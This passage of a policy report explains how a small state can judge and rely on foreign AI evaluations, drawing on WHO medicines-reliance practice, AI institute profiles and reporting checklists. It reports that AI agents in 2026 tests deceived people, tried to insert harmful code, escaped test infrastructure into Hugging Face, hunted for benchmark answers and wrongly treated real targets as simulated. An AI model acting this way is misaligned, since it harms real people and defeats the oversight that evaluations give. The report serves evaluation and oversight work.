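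Other domestic authorities may be able to help. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, independent evaluation occurs mostly in financial supervision and data protection. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells financial institutions to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. If a bank in the invented state used the same supplier as the tax office, such a review could save the security specialist some work. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, whom small units might eventually be able to hire.

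The six could not make a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, test whether it helps people build biological weapons, or examine its internal workings. Nor could they run human uplift studies, a common omission. Only two documents in the mapping's sample mention such studies, one from the European Union and one from the UK institute. The unit also could not retest every update or watch the grid at night, so the operator would need its own staff for that. The head should give the minister this list in writing, because the minister may otherwise assume that the unit covers everything.

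### Twelve African projects and the control of evaluation

A state might hope to acquire the missing skills by joining evaluations with richer partners. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined how much control such partners get. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three published joint testing exercises, asking about four dimensions of each arrangement:

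- Power: who controls the evaluation.
- Access: on what terms, and for how long, the evaluators can use models, computers and data.
- Adequacy: whether the resources and methods are good enough technically and suit the local setting.
- Independence: whether the evaluators can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and continue over time without anyone else's approval.

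Power over an evaluation consists of design authority and infrastructure authority. Design authority covers defining the harms, choosing the tasks and measures, and deciding how to score the results. An institute can hold part of this authority by writing tasks that others score under their own rules. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation needs. In the tax office's test of a hundred letters, the officials would have design authority because they choose the cases and decide what counts as an error. They would not control the infrastructure, because the supplier could withdraw version B.

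The researchers looked for projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 in detail and kept 12 projects. Three researchers separately coded each case from public documents, then settled their differences by discussion.

| Project | Subject | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
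| Multilingual joint test | Model safety in ten languages | External | External | None |
| Agentic joint test | Fraud and data leaks by agents | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech audit | Cultural bias in medical models | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona study | Fetal ultrasound in five African countries | External | External | Not assessed |
| Uhura | Science questions and truthfulness in six languages | African-led | External | Partial |
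| AfroBench | 15 tasks in 64 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Three tasks in 17 languages | African-led | External | Partial |
| Qhala critique | Flaws in a medical benchmark | African-led | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review | AI in African universities | African-led | None used | Of the analysis only |
| Lelapa InkubaLM | A small model for African languages | African-led | Partial | Partial |
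| Sunbird | Speech recognition in two languages | African-led | African-led | High |
| SAfriSenti | Sentiment in tweets in five languages | African-led | African-led | High |

Adan and colleagues call the first four cases "extractive collaboration" because outsiders kept control while African participants supplied data or labour, or evaluators drew on African knowledge. The next five are "dependent innovation", in which Africans led the design but did not control the means to carry out or continue the work. The last three are "constrained independence", limited mainly by a lack of resources.

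Money explains only part of the pattern. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation, needed about 20 hours on high-end processors, and a foundation grant paid for them. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti used their own computers and paid cloud services, and volunteers labelled the tweets. The Barcelona researchers ran their whole study on one ordinary graphics card, so the lack of a supercomputer does not explain why the African hospitals that supplied the scans had no other role. IrokoBench had five sources of support, all short-term. None of the twelve projects had permanent evaluation infrastructure.

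Qhala's review of OpenAI's HealthBench may be the most useful precedent for the six officials. Working from public documents and without running any models, its Kenyan team found that HealthBench relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence, gave too little attention to tropical diseases and made Western assumptions about clinical care. A small unit can criticise an evaluation this way if the documentation is public, although it could not build the replacement Qhala proposed.

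Design authority alone brought no more than partial independence in any of the twelve cases. The researchers count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so independence is linked to infrastructure authority partly by definition, which weakens the finding. With only twelve cases, chosen because their documents were public, they present it as a pattern and claim no statistical result.

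The coding is also debatable. Under the researchers' own rule, evaluators who use a provider's free credits have partial infrastructure authority. The researchers coded Lelapa this way but not AfroBench, which ran on credits from Google and OpenAI. Recoding AfroBench would make two of the groups harder to distinguish, but the projects that ran on such credits would still have reached only partial independence.

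### Who ran the models in the joint tests

To find out whether this division of labour was peculiar to Africa, the same researchers recorded the role of each of the Network's ten members in three exercises: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States did not take part in the last exercise. Seven of them show no documented role because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders.

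| Institute | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led and ran models | Led and ran models | Led and ran models |
| United States | Led and ran models | Analysis only | Did not take part |
| Japan | No documented role | Led and ran models | Language work and analysis only |
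| Australia | No documented role | Designed new parts and ran models | Designed new parts and ran models |
| France | No documented role | Designed new parts | Designed new parts and ran models |
| South Korea | No documented role | Language work and analysis only | Designed new parts and ran models |
| European Union | No documented role | Analysis only | Ran models |
| Canada | No documented role | Language work and analysis only | Language work and analysis only |
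| Kenya | No documented role | Language work and analysis only | Designed new parts |

Every institute that led an exercise also ran models in it. Some of the others ran their own tests, as Australia did twice. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed, something none of the African projects did.

Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second, which was multilingual, its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the third, on agents, they also wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools for them. Seah and colleagues list 79 fraud tasks, so Kenya wrote about one in eight. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform, supplied the labelling guides and led the analysis. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the exercise's design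 without leading it, only Kenya's has no record of running a model.

Canadian staff translated and labelled material in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for both languages and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of them running a model either. Canada is a rich country, so national income alone cannot explain this division of work.

The documents do not show whether Canada or Kenya wanted to run models. Either may have agreed to specialise in languages. Reports also tend to describe the leaders' work more fully than anyone else's, so an activity missing from them may still have taken place. The comparison with Africa is not fully independent, because two of the twelve African cases come from Kenya's part in two of the exercises.

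For the invented state, joining such an exercise would still be worthwhile. Officials who label hundreds of agent records learn how scoring works and where it goes wrong, which prepares them to read the next foreign report. They might not learn to run a test, so the state should ask in advance for direct access to the models and the right to reuse the tasks afterwards, as Adan and colleagues recommend. With both, the officials could repeat the tasks on version B without waiting for another invitation.

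### Whether a competent state still needs to rely

The usual reason given for a state that can judge evaluations to rely on foreign ones, rather than produce its own, is that judging costs less than testing. The fees for using the models do not settle whether this is true, because they vary widely. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a project that compares AI agents recently spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. At that price, the invented state could repeat all 60 runs for about $110. But one pass through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model, and different agent set-ups have differed in cost by a factor of 33 on the same tasks.

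The larger saving is in the work around the runs. An evaluator has to design tasks, build a safe environment for the agent and spend weeks trying to bring out its full ability. A reader can ask how many runs failed, or notice that no task involved an electricity grid, without doing any of this. Nobody seems to have published what it costs to judge an AI evaluation, so the size of the saving is unknown. Experience with medicines supports the view that reliance saves work, since even the well-resourced regulators in WHO's survey relied on others.

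But those regulators had assessed many medicines in full before they relied on anyone else's assessments, and the six officials have never evaluated a frontier model. Judging from a report whether the testers tried hard enough to make an agent misbehave is difficult, especially for someone who has never tried it. Running the small confirmatory test would teach the officials what a report leaves out, which is a good reason to do it even when the result will add little.

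The objection is therefore weak for the tax office, where experienced staff can recognise a bad letter and the officials can check the foreign findings with little effort. It is much stronger for the grid operator, because the officials would need most of the skills required to build the test to judge whether 60 runs in a simulated environment are evidence of how an agent would behave on a real network. If they lack those skills, the head of the unit should tell the minister that nobody in the government can judge the report for that use.

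## Choosing which foreign institutes to rely on

The principle of competence also applies to the foreign authority. WHO expects that authority to maintain its expertise, follow international standards and have a working quality management system. A regulator that relies on other authorities should publish a list of its reference authorities and its criteria for choosing them.

WHO leaves the criteria to each regulator but gives examples, such as whether the foreign authority applies international standards, whether other countries have long recognised it, how near it is and whether the two countries use the same products. These examples carry over unevenly to AI. The UK founded its institute, one of the oldest, only in November 2023, so none has had time to build a long-standing reputation. Distance hardly matters when suppliers sell the same model everywhere over the internet. Shared products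 do matter, because an institute is no use to the invented state if it never tests the models on sale there.

WHO also advises that the foreign system be at least equivalent to the standards the relying authority itself applies. A state that has never tested a frontier model has no such standards, so any institute would meet this condition. The six officials need to compare each institute with the standard they would set if they had the staff to run the test themselves.

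### How WHO assesses medicines regulators

A small medicines regulator can draw on WHO's assessments when judging foreign authorities. Under WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool, introduced in 2016, independent experts examine a country's overall regulatory framework and eight regulatory functions, then place its authority at one of four maturity levels. Level 3 means the regulatory system is stable, well-functioning and integrated.

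Many buyers of medicines used a cruder guide, a group called "stringent regulatory authorities". The group consists of those that, as of October 2015, were members or observers of an international body that harmonises technical requirements for medicines, or had binding recognition agreements with its members. *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), an interview study by WHO staff, reports complaints that the group admitted nobody new and consisted mostly of industrialised countries. Another complaint was that its members counted as stringent in every function and for every product, although the harmonisation body had no mandate to assess anyone's competence.

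WHO is replacing this group with "WHO-listed authorities". It benchmarks each candidate, then separately evaluates how the candidate performs in practice, and can list it for some functions and products but not others. The 27 people interviewed for the study mostly welcomed the change, though some found the evaluation burdensome and many did not fully understand the scheme. One WHO official insisted that the benchmarking tool was meant to build capacity and was never designed for deciding whom to rely on. The study may overstate the approval, since WHO staff examined their own organisation's scheme, and WHO or the participating organisations chose the interviewees.

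### What exists for AI institutes

The Network's membership is the closest thing to a ready-made list for AI. Its ten members have agreed on practices for automated evaluations, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) mentions no procedure for checking whether members follow them. If the invented state listed every member, it would repeat the mistake behind the stringent group by treating membership as proof of competence in every kind of test and leaving out capable evaluators who are not members.

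Outside researchers have begun to rate the institutions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six governance arrangements, including the UK institute and the EU's AI Act, on six dimensions such as accountability and resilience, using grades from "strong" to "failing". Rost acknowledges that the grades are one analyst's judgements. They also concern whether an institution has legitimate and effective authority, not how well it tests models.

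WHO also allows medicines regulators to rely on accreditation to international standards. An AI institute could seek accreditation for its laboratory. Accreditation would be some evidence of orderly procedures, but probably weaker evidence that the testers can bring out a model's full ability.

None of these can replace a WHO listing, so for now the officials have to do their own assessments of the institutes. The officials can at least copy WHO's newer approach and list each institute for particular kinds of test.

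### Six criteria and the evidence for them

| Criterion | Evidence that would meet it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of model access | The institute states which version it tested, for how long, and whether it could switch off the safeguards | It used only the public product but draws conclusions about the model's full ability |
| Technical record | It has published several evaluations of the same kind, with enough detail for others to check them | Its experience is in question-and-answer tests, but the finding concerns an agent |
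| Quality management | It has written procedures, checks that its tasks work and explains its corrections | It changes reports without saying what has changed |
| Freedom from the developer and its own government | It publishes its funding and contracts, and has released findings that neither wanted | A company or a minister can hold back a report |
| Stable mandate | It has a basis in law or a budget for several years, and a permanent head | Its scope changes with each minister |
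| Safe conduct of tests | It limits what agents can reach, watches them as they work and reports incidents | It gives no account of how it contains dangerous tests |

How much access evaluators need depends on the question they are answering. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that developers, evaluators and governments all use the same three terms for levels of access. In a black-box test, evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings, and grey-box access lies in between. A black-box test would be enough for the tax office's letters. For the grid operator's agent, the officials would want testers who could also remove the filters, since the filters might hide what the model would do without them.

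### The UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the UK institute receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). As a trusted tester, the institute can also disable the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

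This access is voluntary. No statute created the institute, and it cannot demand access to a model, order changes to it or stop its release. This is why Rost grades the institute "failing" on corrigibility, the power to correct or halt an AI system. If a developer refuses access before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The six officials should therefore infer nothing from the absence of a UK report on version B, since the institute may have been busy or the supplier may have refused access.

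A UK test also doesn't mean that the developer fixed what the testers found. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026 (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), one speaker said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models but neither accepted nor disputed the rest. If the speaker was right, the outcome differed from that of the GPT-5 test, after which the weaknesses were fixed before release.

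The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. It credits the existing institute with "world-class technical capacity" but sees no link between that institute's tests and regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The government has not ruled out legislation.

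The institute's lack of these powers matters less to a relying state than to the British public, because it does not make a finding less accurate. But it limits which models the institute sees and gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, with shared data and joint publications. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have committed to working with the institute in agreements with the UK government. The best evidence of its independence is a report it has since published, which reflected badly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and on its own procedures.

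Its mandate is less secure. Rost counts two changes in 15 months, which narrowed the mandate from AI safety in general to national security. It now excludes bias and discrimination, so the tax office could not learn from the institute whether version B writes harsher letters to some groups of taxpayers.

The officials might also wait a long time for answers. In September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had left a meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months. The request concerned AI and the workforce, not a particular evaluation, but six officials abroad are unlikely to get faster replies than Parliament. They would also be competing for the institute's time, since many other countries want to learn from its work, the technology secretary said in April, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security,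 minister says* (2026).

### The testing incidents of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reflected badly on everyone involved. In late July, the institute gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge, over 122 runs, to compare two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that targeted real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceived people while doing so. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute published the report in August, although *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* dates it to July.

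AISI does not call this an escape, because it had deliberately given the agents internet access. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed an escape on 21 July. Its models had exploited an unknown flaw in the testing infrastructure, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 6 August Meta disclosed an incident at an outside testing firm, where a configuration error had let a Meta model onto the internet. eWeek describes both the OpenAI and Meta incidents.

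Such failures concern a relying state even if it only reads the results. A test agent that escapes onto the internet could attack the state's own grid operator. The results may also become unreliable, since OpenAI's models were looking for the solutions to the benchmark they were supposed to solve.

In AISI's tests, nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (about 21 per cent) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 for the other five models. These runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts in public places that later agents found and used. The estimate that 60 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 5 per cent assumes independence, so the officials should ask how the testers kept the runs apart.

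Several of the causes were failures of quality management. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it appear to the agent that the task had no permitted solution. AISI was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and it had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour.

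AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs. In August it said that it intended to have METR review the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluations. Later that month it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

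Dropping the UK institute from the list over the incident would be a mistake, because it would penalise disclosure and favour institutes that have reported nothing, perhaps because they have not looked. The officials should instead put the same questions about containment to every institute. If their own 60 runs came from the UK institute and predate the incident, they should ask whether its audit of past evaluations covered those runs, since a finding of "no unsanctioned action" is weak evidence if nobody was watching for one.

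### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is open about its national purpose. It advocates for US interests and takes part in the Network to further practices that, in NIST's words, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". When CAISI published its first evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented it in political terms, as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, although adoption describes the market more than the models.

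An institute's stated interest is a reason to check how it obtained its measurements, though it does not make them wrong. CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) holds up fairly well. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included two that it describes as held out and uncontaminated. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors in its set-up. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with about two months based on DeepSeek's figures. But it also found the model cheaper than the closest American one on five of seven benchmarks, which does not serve an interest in promoting American industry.

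CAISI's headline figure, an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4, depends on choices that a different buyer might not make, such as giving equal weight to five domains. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, about as well as the leading American models. On a cybersecurity test, it solved an estimated 32 per cent of the tasks, against 71 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The eight-month figure includes the cybersecurity result, which may not matter to a tax office looking for a drafting assistant.

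Comparisons can also mislead without containing anything false. In the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which CAISI (2026) published in July, the testers reported that the Chinese model's safeguards had not prevented offensive cyber operations. They had no comparable result for the American models, whose safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full ability. The testers disclose this and other limits, such as the lack of active defenders on the simulated network, but someone who read only the key findings might conclude that the American safeguards had performed better. CAISI updated the assessment on 12 August without listing the changes, so officials who use it should keep a dated copy.

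CAISI's future is a bigger problem than its past reports. CIO Dive reports that in May 2026 NIST announced that the centre would test new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, then took the announcement down. A presidential order of 2 June set up a voluntary review before release, in which the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it at the time.

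By November the Associated Press was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently a new name for CAISI. Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The officials can still use the reports that are already public, but they should not design a procedure that needs new ones. A classified test also does not help a state that cannot read the results.

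### The European AI Office and METR

Unlike the British and American institutes, the European AI Office can act on its findings, and its powers come from a law approved by the European Parliament. Rost grades the AI Act "adequate" on corrigibility but describes late technical standards, postponed obligations and member states that had not designated their national authorities. Most of these delays affect national supervision of particular applications, so they are weak evidence about how well the Office tests general-purpose models.

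There is also less evidence of how well the Office tests models. It ran cybersecurity tests in the Network's joint exercise, but others designed them. Its contract with METR is sensible for a new body, but a state that relied on the Office for a finding about loss of control might largely be relying on METR. Before they list the Office, the six officials should ask for a completed model evaluation and an account of how its staff contain dangerous tests.

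METR could be a reference institute under WHO's definition. It is not part of any government, and the European contract and AISI's choice of METR as reviewer suggest that public bodies trust its judgement. It has also published findings unfavourable to the companies. According to Rost, METR compared the developers' safety policies and found no common threshold for a dangerous capability.

But no law guarantees METR a mandate, a budget or access to a model. The officials would need to know who funds it, what developers provide and on what terms, and whether a developer can delay or veto a report.

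### A list for the invented state

With this evidence, the six officials could publish a list like the following.

| Institute | Listed for | Not listed for | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber capabilities, and the behaviour of agents in tests run under its new controls | Fair treatment of taxpayers; any assumption that the developer fixed a fault | The outcome of METR's planned review |
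| CAISI | Capability measurements in reports already public | Advice on choosing between American and Chinese suppliers; classified tests | A permanent head and a return to regular publication |
| European AI Office | Nothing yet | All tests, for the time being | A published evaluation with its methods |
| METR | Agent behaviour, one report at a time | Tests whose funding or terms of access are unknown | A full statement of its funding and its agreements with developers |

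Another state could reasonably draw up a different list from the same facts. A member of the European Union, for instance, might list the AI Office at once because the same law binds both. WHO's requirement to publish the criteria lets suppliers and citizens see why an institute is missing and challenge the reason.

A listing covers the institute's work in general, so the officials still have to read each report. If the report with the 60 runs came from an unlisted body, they can use it to draw up questions for the supplier but should not give it significant weight in the decision about the grid.

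### Reliance at second hand

Suppose a neighbouring country has already allowed its grid operator to use the agent, based on the same 60 runs. The energy ministry might mistake this approval for independent evidence.

For such cases, WHO's August 2020 draft, *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), set the rule "no reliance on a fully relied upon outcome". In the final text, WHO made this a recommendation with exceptions but did not specify which cases they cover.

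The exception is easier to defend for medicines. WHO expects the manufacturer to confirm that the product is the same in each country and to give every regulator essentially the same documentation, so an authority late in the chain can still check the evidence. The neighbour's energy ministry may have no documentation beyond the foreign report, and the supplier may have changed the model since the test. Qualifications also tend to get lost as a result is passed on. "No unsanctioned action in 60 runs, in English, with version A" can become "tested" in the neighbour's decision and "approved abroad" in the supplier's brochure. The neighbour's approval adds no evidence if it only repeats the original result.

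The stricter rule in the 2020 draft therefore suits AI better for any decision to permit a use. The officials should trace each finding to the people who ran the test and give no weight to approvals based only on that finding. If the neighbour has added evidence of its own, such as six months of records from its grid, that part is an original assessment and the officials can rely on it.

Officials should apply the same rule within a single report, because institutes borrow from each other and from developers. For example, CAISI's benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 included a science test developed by OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek. This does not discredit the result, and DeepSeek did about as well on that test as two of the three American models. But officials need to know which parts of an evaluation the institute designed and ran itself before they can judge those parts by the institute's record.

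Warnings justify an exception. If the neighbour suspends its agent because a foreign institute has found a serious fault in version B, the ministry should be free to suspend its own operator's agent the same day and read the institute's report afterwards. Waiting for the report could lead to a blackout, whereas a needless suspension would mean a few days of extra work for the engineers.

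## What an evaluation report must disclose, and what the state must publish

Under its transparency principle, WHO expects a relying regulator to explain whom it relies on and why, and encourages regulators that want others to rely on their work to publish assessment reports in a common language. The six officials therefore have to obtain the evidence behind the 60 runs and later explain publicly how they interpreted it.

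### Obtaining the full report

The relying regulator should start with the public assessment report. If there is none, or if it leaves out confidential details the regulator needs, the manufacturer should supply its own copy. If the manufacturer has no copy, the regulator can ask the reference authority, which may need the manufacturer's consent before it shares anything. The two authorities may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement and use a secure channel.

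This order works for AI, but the second step is weaker. A company that wants to sell a medicine must satisfy the regulator, so it has a reason to hand over the report. The supplier of version B can sell to almost anyone in the invented state without doing so. The government can insist on the report only where it controls a decision. The tax office could make the full report a condition of its contract, and the energy ministry could refuse to consider the agent without it. Even then, a local reseller may never have seen the report.

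The officials should check any copy from the supplier, because the supplier chose what to send. The institute could confirm the report's date and page count without disclosing its content.

An institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement may refuse to share more than it has published, since the developer could end its access. It is more likely to answer a narrow question than to hand over the whole file. For example, it might say how many of the 60 runs ended in a technical failure even if it cannot release the records.

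WHO also lists the lack of a common language and the cost of translation as barriers to reliance. The six officials may read English well, but the minister and the grid engineers may not. A translated summary can easily change "the testers observed no unsanctioned action" to "the agent takes no unsanctioned actions", so one of the six should check the translation of every finding that the decision depends on.

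### A checklist for AI evaluations

| Item | What the evaluators should state | What to ask about the 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version, test date and the company that ran the model | Was this version A as sold, or an earlier test copy? |
| Access | What the testers could see and change, and for how long | Did they have days or weeks? |
| Safeguards | Whether these were on or off, and why | Did filters stop anything the agent tried to do? |
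| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and settings tried, including discarded ones | Did anyone try to make the agent exceed its permissions? |
| Tasks | Content, language and test environment | Did any task involve industrial equipment? |
| Number of runs | Runs started, completed and excluded, and how many different tasks | Sixty tasks once each, or six tasks ten times each? |
| Scoring | What counted as an event, and who or what decided | Did a failed attempt count? |
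| Uncertainty | A range for each result, with its assumptions | What rate could 60 clean runs have missed? |
| Withheld material | What kind of material, and whether the conclusions depend on it | Are there other results on this agent? |
| Control of the text | Who could edit, delay or block publication | Did the developer ask for changes? |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access, which are access to the model, information about it and time for testing. It combines these into three access levels, from black-box testing with minimal information to white-box testing with comprehensive information. The UK institute and Apollo, a research group, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments take more than 20 working days. Testers with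 only a few days can run tests they already have, but they have little chance to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

The officials should ask about safeguards separately, because a developer can give black-box testers a copy of the model that does not refuse requests. If the filters were on during the 60 runs, the finding describes the model and filters together and may no longer hold if the supplier changes the filters. If they were off, a clean result is stronger evidence about the model but does not describe the product the grid operator would buy.

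Scoring can also hide harmful behaviour. After the UK institute's incident in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think it is in a simulation. If the testers behind the 60 runs had excused an agent on those grounds, "no unsanctioned action" would mean much less than it seems to.

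### What the Network asks evaluators to report

The Network's February 2026 consensus supports much of this checklist. According to AISI, the Network's members agree that evaluators should explain their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and include estimates of uncertainty. They also want quality checks, such as reading the records of what a model did, even when money is short.

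The members left five questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, an account of how the thing measured could lead to harm
- what evaluators should prioritise
- what they should share and what they should keep back
- how flexible report templates should be
- how to test whole systems

By July, AISI could point to posts from the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes on three of these questions. Each post gives one institute's view, so the officials should not cite it as the Network's position.

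The NAAIMES guidance that members completed the same month is more specific. It asks evaluators to record the model version, every relevant setting and the company that ran the model, because the same model can perform differently with different providers. For example, one provider might compress it to save computing power. Evaluators should document whether safeguards were on, justify the choice, and describe any attempts to get around them. They should keep complete records of the runs as well as the averages.

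Much of the guidance concerns mistakes that don't show in a final score. Evaluators should not report a model's score on the same questions they used to tune their prompts, which the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. Evaluators should also look for cheating, such as searching for the answers online, and report any sign that the model noticed it was being tested, though a model may notice without mentioning it.

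Some evaluators give a model several attempts at each task and count a success if any attempt works, a rule called "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts would score about 65 per cent with ten attempts, because 1 − 0.9^10 is about 0.65. Two institutes that allow different numbers of attempts could therefore publish very different scores for identical behaviour, which matters when officials compare their reports.

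### CAISI's draft practices

The Network's guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. Its practices are voluntary. The draft's first part deals with objectives and the choice of benchmarks, the second with running the tests, and the third with analysing and reporting the results.

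The Network's document largely follows the first two parts but has no chapter matching the third, which a relying state would use most. CAISI had such readers in mind, since it invited comments from procurement specialists and others who use evaluation reports. The Network's July document still referred to the January draft, so officials who adopt these practices should note which version they used.

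Neither document solves the grid operator's problem. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offers it research findings on agent reliability. The Network considers many of its practices useful for testing agents, but refers evaluators to other sources for advice on the agent's tools and isolated test environment.

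None of the Network's eight points of consensus concerns a developer's power to edit or block a report. ISED comes closest, because it wants evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and their relationship with the developer. It also mentions a report template from CAISI. The officials could send the supplier a similar template, with one line added for withheld material and another for control of the text.

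### Two government evaluations against the checklist

Readers can check the UK institute's cybersecurity test of July 2026 against much of the list, partly because the incident led both the institute and the developer to explain it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and the task as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The agents had internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. From these details, a tax official can easily see that the test conditions were very different from those of a drafting assistant without tools.

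The number of events depends on whether one counts actions or runs. Abdullahi (2026) reports the number of actions in the headline, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Those 19 actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, so about 8 per cent of runs were affected, not the almost 16 per cent obtained by dividing 19 by 122. For Mythos 5 alone, nine of 43 runs were affected. If the runs had been independent, the 95 per cent range for the underlying rate would be roughly 11 to 35 per cent. They were not independent, so the uncertainty is greater.

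UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that the institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October of why the model had behaved this way. Relying states rarely get two accounts of one test. Before treating the two analyses as independent, their officials should ask whether either organisation could change the other's text.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST dates to April 2026, identifies the model version particularly well. Because the model's weights are public, another government could download the same files and repeat the public tests. It could not repeat the two tests that CAISI kept private to prevent models from training on the answers. Keeping those tests private is reasonable, provided readers know which results they can check.

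The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was updated in August without explanation. Institutes could therefore add a version number for each report to the checklist, as the Network wants evaluators to number each version of their evaluation code.

### What 60 clean runs can rule out

The upper limit of almost 5 per cent assumes that the agent has the same probability p of taking an unsanctioned action in every run, and that the runs are independent. The probability of 60 clean runs is then (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, gives:

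p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 per cent.

If the operator extended the agent to the whole network and ran it 10,000 times a month, this limit would allow about 490 unsanctioned actions a month.

This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But the clean result is weak evidence that the rate is very low, because an agent that misbehaved in 1 per cent of runs would still pass such a test 55 per cent of the time. On the full network, that agent would take about 100 unsanctioned actions a month. To lower the upper limit to one a month, the testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

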